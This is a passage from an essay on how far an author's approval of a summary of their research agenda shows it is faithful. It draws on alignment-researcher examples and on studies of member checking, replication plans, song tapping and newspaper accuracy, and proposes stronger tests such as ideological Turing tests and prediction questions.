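In a similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that participants were less confident in reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the reversal. If this carries over to author review, explainers could ask the originator to rate their confidence that each main claim matches their view. A claim with a low rating would be worth rechecking, even if the originator couldn't find anything wrong with it.

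### Omissions and views that have moved

As with Shah's newsletter drafts, an originator may overlook an omission or assume there was no room for the missing point. In the model, this lowers the chances of noticing and reporting an omission, so c is probably much lower for omissions than for false claims.

An author's view can also change between writing the original text and reviewing a summary of it. Shortly after his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo wrote a comment that he said he endorsed "more than my claims in the original debate", according to the log in Shah and Yudkowsky. If he had reviewed a summary of the debate at that point, he could have checked it against what he had said or against what he now thought, and his approval alone wouldn't show which. Explainers can avoid this ambiguity by asking whether the summary matches the original text and whether it matches the author's current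 view, and by dating the answers.

The same example also supports author review. Someone comparing a summary with the transcript could not have learned which of his claims Ngo still stood by. Only the originator can report beliefs they haven't written down, including how much an argument matters to them and whether they have dropped it. A reviewer who misses half the ambiguous sentences may still be the only person who can supply this information.

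### Why a record of errors is reassuring

Christiano's corrections to Zhu's early drafts made his later approval more credible, and the model can be used to estimate roughly how much such a record can matter. Suppose readers think the originator is equally likely to be careful (c = 0.7) or a skimmer (c = 0.2). A report of a real error then raises the chance that the originator is careful from 50% to about 78%, because careful reviewers report errors three and a half times as often as skimmers.

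Suppose the explainer writes a new draft that is as likely to contain a serious error as the old one, and the originator raises no objection. The chance of a serious error is then about 22%, compared with about 27% without the earlier correction.

This is a fairly small improvement, and it depends on the new draft being no more error-prone than average. Someone who made one serious mistake may have misunderstood the agenda more broadly and made others, so a long list of corrections suggests that the draft was weak as well as that the reviewer was careful. The list is most useful when the explainer describes the errors, because readers can then see whether they were isolated or came from one misconception.

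### Why rejecting wrong readings is slow

The commenter who watched Christiano veto Yudkowsky's interpretations under Zhu's FAQ expected slow progress, and a small example shows how slow. Suppose an agenda involves five choices with two options each, such as whether training relies on imitation or rewards. An explainer could describe it in 32 ways, only one of which is right. If the originator only says "that isn't my view", and the explainer tries the other combinations at random, it will take 15 or 16 vetoes on average to find the right one. If the originator says which of the five choices are wrong, the explainer can get everything right at the next attempt.

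Explainers don't guess at random, and even a bare "no" may help them locate the problem. The commenter acknowledged this but thought progress would still be slow because each round of comments took so long. They suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano sit down together for a weekend. Another reader replied that this might be more efficient, but everybody else would lose the chance to learn from the discussion.

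A long series of vetoes also makes the final approval harder to interpret, because an originator who has rejected a dozen versions may accept one that is close enough just to be finished. The best response to a wrong sentence is to supply a replacement, as Yudkowsky did when he gave Shah the wording "by default". Writing a replacement takes the originator a little longer than a veto, but it can save several rounds of guessing.

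### Stronger tests than approval

An explainer who wants better evidence of fidelity can try one of several tests that demand more than a sign-off.

#### Restating the view and passing as someone who holds it

A reader commenting on EconLog (2011), an economics blog, described debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each debater stated a position and then answered the opponent's questions. The opponent then had to restate the position until its holder was satisfied. This improves on an ordinary sign-off because the opponent asks questions before restating the position, and the holder has to listen to the whole restatement. But the holder still judges the restatement, and can read their intended meaning into an ambiguous sentence.

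Caplan's version of the test, in *The Ideological Turing Test*, removes some of this leniency because the judges don't know which participant is the pretender. They can't make allowances, as Soares could when he judged Shah's answer "Passable". But the test is hard to arrange for a research agenda, because the organiser needs several people who hold the view to compete with the pretender and several more to judge, and some agendas have only one real adherent.

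Another drawback of blind judging is that the wrong vocabulary can give the pretender away. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger says he cares whether someone can correctly describe a person's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate the person's jargon. This is a better standard for explainers, who often have to replace the jargon for their readers. Bensinger contrasts it with "steelmanning", or answering the best version of an argument even if nobody has made it. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. An originator might still be tempted to approve a steelmanned version in a summary because it makes them look good.

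Zack M. Davis disagreed in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He usually wants to understand the world rather than other people's models of it, and he doesn't want critics to have to pass his ITT before telling him about a flaw in his ideas. This is a good point about criticism, since a reader can find a mistake in one of Christiano's proofs without understanding his whole agenda. But it has less force against using the test on explainers, who are trying to describe what somebody else thinks. Davis also considers the ITT a useful check that two people aren't talking past each other.

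Caplan also argues that the test can help show whether a view is true. In his account, a position is more likely to be right if nearly everyone who can explain it correctly agrees with it, and less likely if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. He admits that this guide is imperfect, because people may learn to explain a position well when they were already inclined to agree with it, which would produce the same pattern even if the position were false. But the test does provide some evidence about truth, which the originator's approval can't.

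The ITT measures how well the explainer understands the view, and someone who understands it perfectly may still write a confusing summary.

#### Predicting an answer to a new question

In another test, the explainer writes down a prediction of how the originator would answer a question they haven't discussed, and the originator answers it before seeing the prediction. This keeps the originator from reading the right meaning into the explainer's words.

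Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* helps explain why new questions are so revealing. Wentworth imagines two people's models of the world as computer programs that differ in only one number. Because other parts of the programs depend on that number, their results can be very different in many places. Similarly, an explainer can have one wrong belief about an agenda that doesn't affect any of the passages they have summarised but leads them to give wrong answers elsewhere.

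For example, someone could have asked Nguyen how long iteration would take if training an AI system took three months. Nguyen would probably have said it was hard to tell, while Christiano would have said three months, since he thinks of iteration as part of training. Their different answers would have exposed the misconception behind almost a third of Christiano's comments.

The test also suits claims about what causes a disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces many of his differences with Christiano to a single one, and applies it to cases such as air conditioners and large bureaucracies. A LessWrong curator thought this was fairly accurate but encouraged someone on the other side to say whether they agreed. Wentworth could go further by predicting what Christiano would say about a case neither has written about.

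A single correct prediction could be luck, but the explainer can make several. Someone guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. The questions should be ones that someone with a plausible misreading would get wrong, because an explainer who misunderstands the agenda could easily get ten uncontroversial questions right. Giving ten short answers would also take the originator less time than checking a long draft.

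An explainer may fail to predict the originator's answers because the agenda itself is unclear. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions from his theory of consequentialism, partly to find out whether it was a precise idea or an "evocative" metaphor. He suspected that some theories are too poorly defined to predict anything reliably. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard for some useful ideas, since nobody judges calculus by whether it predicted something impressive. If an agenda is unfinished, its originator may have no answer to a new question, or may give a different answer a month later. Nobody can reliably predict answers that the originator wouldn't repeat, so an explainer can check for this by asking the originator the same question twice, some time apart.

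#### Asking a third person to use the summary

Testing whether the summary itself works requires someone other than the explainer to rely on it. The explainer could give a reader who is new to the agenda only the summary and ask them to use it to, for example, decide which of six proposed experiments would help the agenda or work out how the agenda would handle a particular task. The originator would then judge the reader's answer.

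A reader who gets stuck may reveal an omission that both the originator and the explainer overlooked, and one who confidently does the wrong thing may reveal an ambiguous sentence. Similarly, in the hospital study, both interns were happy with the handover, and the researchers found the problem only by comparing what the departing intern considered most important with what the incoming intern had understood.

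This test is the most direct check on whether readers come away with the originator's view, but it takes the most work, and its results can mislead. A well-read tester may fill gaps in the summary from memory, and a newcomer may fail a hard task even with a good summary. To allow for this, the explainer can give the same task to a second newcomer who has read the originator's own posts. If both fail in the same way, the summary probably isn't the main problem. If only the reader of the summary fails, the explainer knows which passages to rewrite, whatever the originator said about the draft.

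## Evidence on author review from other fields

None of the explainers in the alignment cases measured how well author review works. Shah came closest when he wrote that authors were usually happy with his drafts apart from some nitpicks, but he didn't say how many authors he asked, how many answered, or how many errors they caught. Measuring this would be hard because the best judge of a summary's accuracy is usually the originator, and the originator's judgement is what would be tested.

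Some researchers have measured what happens when people in other fields review accounts of their own words or work. The results bear on the three steps of review: reading the account, noticing problems and reporting them.

### Interviewees who review researchers' accounts

Researchers who rely on interviews often send participants a transcript or a draft of the findings and ask whether it is right. They call this member checking.

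Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, describe an unusually careful attempt. They had interviewed 63 people with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, about how they noticed the change in their skin and decided to get help. Months later, they wrote a four-page summary of the findings in everyday language, with quotations and blank spaces for comments. They posted it to 50 participants with a stamped return envelope, leaving out the 13 who had died, were too ill or might have moved.

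Twenty-eight people (56%) sent it back. Sixteen of them had written substantial comments, eight had written very little and four had written nothing. So even with this help, only about a third of those sent the summary commented on it in depth.

Almost everyone who replied agreed with the findings. The team had planned to redo parts of the analysis if participants didn't recognise their own experiences, but found no need to. However, the form made it easy to agree. One statement, followed by "Do you agree?", was that few people understand melanoma well. A patient can hardly know how well other patients understand it. Another statement was that people sometimes don't think a change in their skin is serious enough to see a doctor. One participant answered "not in my case", which is compatible with the statement. Birt and colleagues also mention a concern that patients may accept a researcher's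 account as they would a doctor's advice.

Originators are less likely to defer to an explainer, because they are the experts, but they can just as easily agree with a statement too vague to be wrong. The study is most informative about whether people read the summary, and even there it leaves a large gap. The 22 people who didn't reply may have read the summary and agreed with it, or thrown it away unopened.

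#### What busy professionals changed

The interviewees in a Canadian study had more in common with alignment researchers. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, emailed transcripts to 51 government representatives, health-system leaders and other experts whom they had interviewed about cancer screening policy. Twenty-two (43%) replied. Six of those had no changes, and the other 16 made a total of 342 changes. Some interviewees admitted that they hadn't read the transcript carefully because it was too long.

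| What interviewees did | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Reworded a statement without changing its meaning | 204 |
| Added a new statement | 43 |
| Deleted a statement | 39 |
| Corrected a transcription error | 39 |
| Supplied a detail they had forgotten in the interview | 11 |
| Corrected a detail they had got wrong in the interview | 6 |

One of the researchers had already checked each transcript against the recording, so few transcription errors remained. Interviewees mostly tidied up their own sentences. Seven of them also deleted things they had said, including some of the most important or controversial remarks in the study. Most of the revised transcripts were therefore less accurate records of the conversations than the originals.

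Three interviewees made 130 of the 204 rewordings. The number of changes evidently depends on the reviewer as well as the text, so a summary with many corrections isn't necessarily bad.

An originator's rewordings are more likely to matter than these, because someone else wrote the summary and may have misunderstood the agenda. But an originator can also use the review to remove an awkward claim, and an explainer who accepts every change may end up describing what the originator wishes they had said.

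Hagens and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want an accurate transcript should check it themselves and then ask particular interviewees specific questions. This should help with reading, but it would probably have missed the six details that interviewees had got wrong, because nobody else knew they were wrong.

#### Sending a draft or offering one

How researchers deliver the text may also affect how many people read it. For *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, a researcher offered 15 interviewees a copy of their transcript, and two accepted. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 participants took up an optional review. Four suggested minor changes, which did not affect the analysis. For *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, researchers gave each of 15 participants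 a printed transcript in a sealed envelope within a week of the interview, and seven days to return it. All 15 responded, and 12 made no changes.

These studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in response rates to whether the draft was sent upfront. Still, someone who sends authors a draft summary with a deadline will probably hear back more often than someone who offers to send one on request.

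#### Whether the findings got better

In 2017, David Thomas reviewed the literature on member checking and found little evidence that it improved research findings. He considered it useful for other purposes, such as getting participants' approval for quotations when researchers can't guarantee anonymity. A more recent paper, *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*, still describes the tangible benefits of member checking as "unclear".

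This is weaker evidence against member checking than it seems. Birt and colleagues point out that researchers seldom spend more than a sentence on how they did the checking and what resulted, so improvements could easily go unrecorded. Thomas was also most sceptical about research that aims at general theories, where no participant is an authority on the result. But a summary of an agenda is supposed to represent the view of one person, who is the authority on it.

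### Psychologists asked about replications of their work

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading journals. Before collecting data, the replication teams asked the original authors for feedback on the replication plans. Such a plan is a bit like a summary, because an outsider produces a version of someone's work and the author can say whether it is faithful. Between 36% and 47% of the original findings held up, depending on the measure.

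*Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016) argued that many replications had failed because they weren't faithful enough to the original studies. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. According to Gilbert and colleagues, the original authors endorsed 69% of the replication plans. Replications with an endorsed plan succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the others 15.4%.

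Judging by these figures, an author's approval looks like an excellent guide to fidelity, though Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that it was imperfect. Some authors might have knowingly endorsed a poor plan or discovered its faults too late, and others might have refused because they doubted their own study.

#### What counted as an endorsement

*Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016) showed that the unendorsed group included 11 authors who had raised concerns and 18 who had never responded. The comparison therefore treated silence as disapproval. The temptation with alignment summaries is to treat silence as approval, which is no better founded.

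The endorsements were also second-hand. According to a later paper by some of the people involved, each replication team itself decided whether an author endorsed its plan, based on whether it had dealt with the author's concerns. An author whose concerns were only partly addressed might have disagreed with the team's decision.

Anderson and colleagues thought the authors' doubts about their own findings could explain the pattern. Researchers in betting markets, given only a brief description of each finding, had managed to predict which ones would fail to replicate, so the authors may have had their suspicions too. By contrast, ratings of how closely a replication resembled the original had almost no relationship with whether it succeeded (a correlation of 0.015). If doubt works the same way in alignment, an originator who is losing faith in an agenda may be slow to approve even an accurate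 summary of it.

#### A test of the criticised plans

Anderson and colleagues proposed revising the unendorsed plans and trying again. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) did this for 10 of the 11 plans that authors had criticised. They revised each plan to address the criticisms, and the original authors or other experts formally reviewed it until a journal editor accepted it. Several laboratories then ran the old and revised versions, with almost 14,000 participants in total.

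On average, the revised plans produced almost the same effect sizes as the old ones. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones. Two of the ten revised plans produced a statistically significant result, while none of the old plans did.

Gilbert and colleagues had used four of the ten studies as examples of unfaithful replication. A negative number in the table means the effect went the wrong way.

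| Study | Main revision | Original effect | Old plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial attitudes in the US | American participants instead of Italians | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Students imagining that a professor calls on them | Students at elite universities instead of online workers | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reconciliation after a conflict | A story about losing a flat instead of one about a honeymoon | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
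| Children finding targets on a screen | Younger children and a larger screen | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Only the reconciliation study improved by a reliable amount, and its effect was still a third of the original size. The study of racial attitudes had succeeded with Italian participants in 2015. It did worse when the researchers moved it back to the United States, although using Italians had seemed an obvious flaw.

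Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expert review is useless. Some of the original findings may have been flukes, and no plan can reproduce an effect that doesn't exist. They also tested only ten studies, and the researchers who wrote the old plans were competent and had already tried to be faithful.

In the experiment, the authors were right that the replication plans differed from their studies, but most of the differences they noticed don't seem to explain why the replications failed. An originator who objects that "I don't believe this" has a stronger case, since no experiment can show that someone is wrong about their own beliefs. But an objection that a sentence will mislead readers is a prediction about other people, and it could be as wrong as the psychologists' predictions were.

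### Tapping out a tune

Authors can also fail to predict that readers will be confused. For her doctoral research at Stanford in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120.

The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. The result is another reason to expect that originators won't notice when a terse summary leaves out an explanation.

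The size of the gap won't carry over to summaries, because tapping removes a song's melody and words, while a summary keeps much more of the original. Keysar and Henly's speakers, who used whole sentences, overestimated their success by much less than the tappers did. A summary full of undefined terms is probably closer to tapping than one that explains its terms.

### News sources who marked the errors

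Since the 1930s, researchers have measured the accuracy of newspapers by sending stories to people named in them and asking what was wrong. Scott Maier, working with Philip Meyer, published the largest American survey in 2005. Stray says it covered 4,800 consecutive stories in 14 newspapers. According to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, the sources found factual errors in nearly half of the stories, and 61% had errors when subjective ones were included. But Maier later gave the figures as 22 newspapers and an error rate of just over 59% in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*.

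The result also holds for Swiss newspapers. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl used much the same method in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* and found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories that sources reviewed, compared with 48% in the United States.

When asked, people notice many errors in stories about themselves. Many are trivial, such as a wrong age or job title. An explainer can easily get an originator's job title wrong too, but it would matter little to readers.

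#### Whether the sources were right

In these surveys, the source decides what counts as an error. Tillinghast, in *Newspaper Errors*, also asked the reporters, who disputed most of the errors that sources claimed. He concluded that many of the supposed errors were differences of opinion. For instance, a source could think a story overemphasized an angle that the reporter considered highly newsworthy.

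The usual checklist has 14 types of error. Tillinghast explains that researchers generally divide them into objective errors, which are mistakes of fact, and subjective errors, which are mistakes of judgement. The source is almost certainly right about a misspelt name, which is an objective error, but the reporter may have a good answer to a complaint about overemphasis, which is a subjective one, because a news story is supposed to tell readers what matters to them, and that may not be what matters to the source.

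An explainer has less room than a journalist to dismiss an originator's comments as differences of opinion. How much weight Christiano puts on an argument is part of his view, so a summary that gives it the wrong weight misdescribes his view. Most of his remarks on Nguyen's draft concerned scope, emphasis or wording, and a journalist might have dismissed several of them. An explainer can still treat a disagreement about what to explain at length as a difference of opinion, since readers may need several paragraphs on an idea that the originator finds obvious.

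#### Who told the newspaper

Maier and Meyer found that only about one in ten sources who found errors told the newspaper. Many of the rest thought the error was too small to bother with. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

Maier followed up the flawed stories at ten newspapers. Slate reports that he started with 3,600 stories and that about 69% of the sources completed the survey, identifying 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers printed corrections for 23 of those stories. Of the 130 sources who said they had complained, four got a correction.

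If originators were as reluctant, their silence would be almost no evidence that a summary was accurate. In the simple model of review, if an originator noticed every serious error but reported only one in ten, silence would lower the probability of a serious error only from 40% to 37.5%.

Originators have better reasons to speak up than the newspapers' sources did. An explainer who sends a draft has asked for corrections and can still make them, whereas the newspapers had already gone to print. Shah acted on every objection to his debate summary, so his reviewers had little reason to think objecting was futile. The one-in-ten figure is a better guide to what happens when an explainer publishes first and waits for complaints. Even then, the originator has to find the summary, while many of the newspapers' sources had seen the story.

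In the survey, people who had mostly kept quiet about errors reported them in about half of the stories when a researcher sent them a form. Newspapers and broadcasters can also find more errors by looking harder for their own mistakes. After National Public Radio adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting errors, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, probably because it was catching more of its mistakes rather than making many more.
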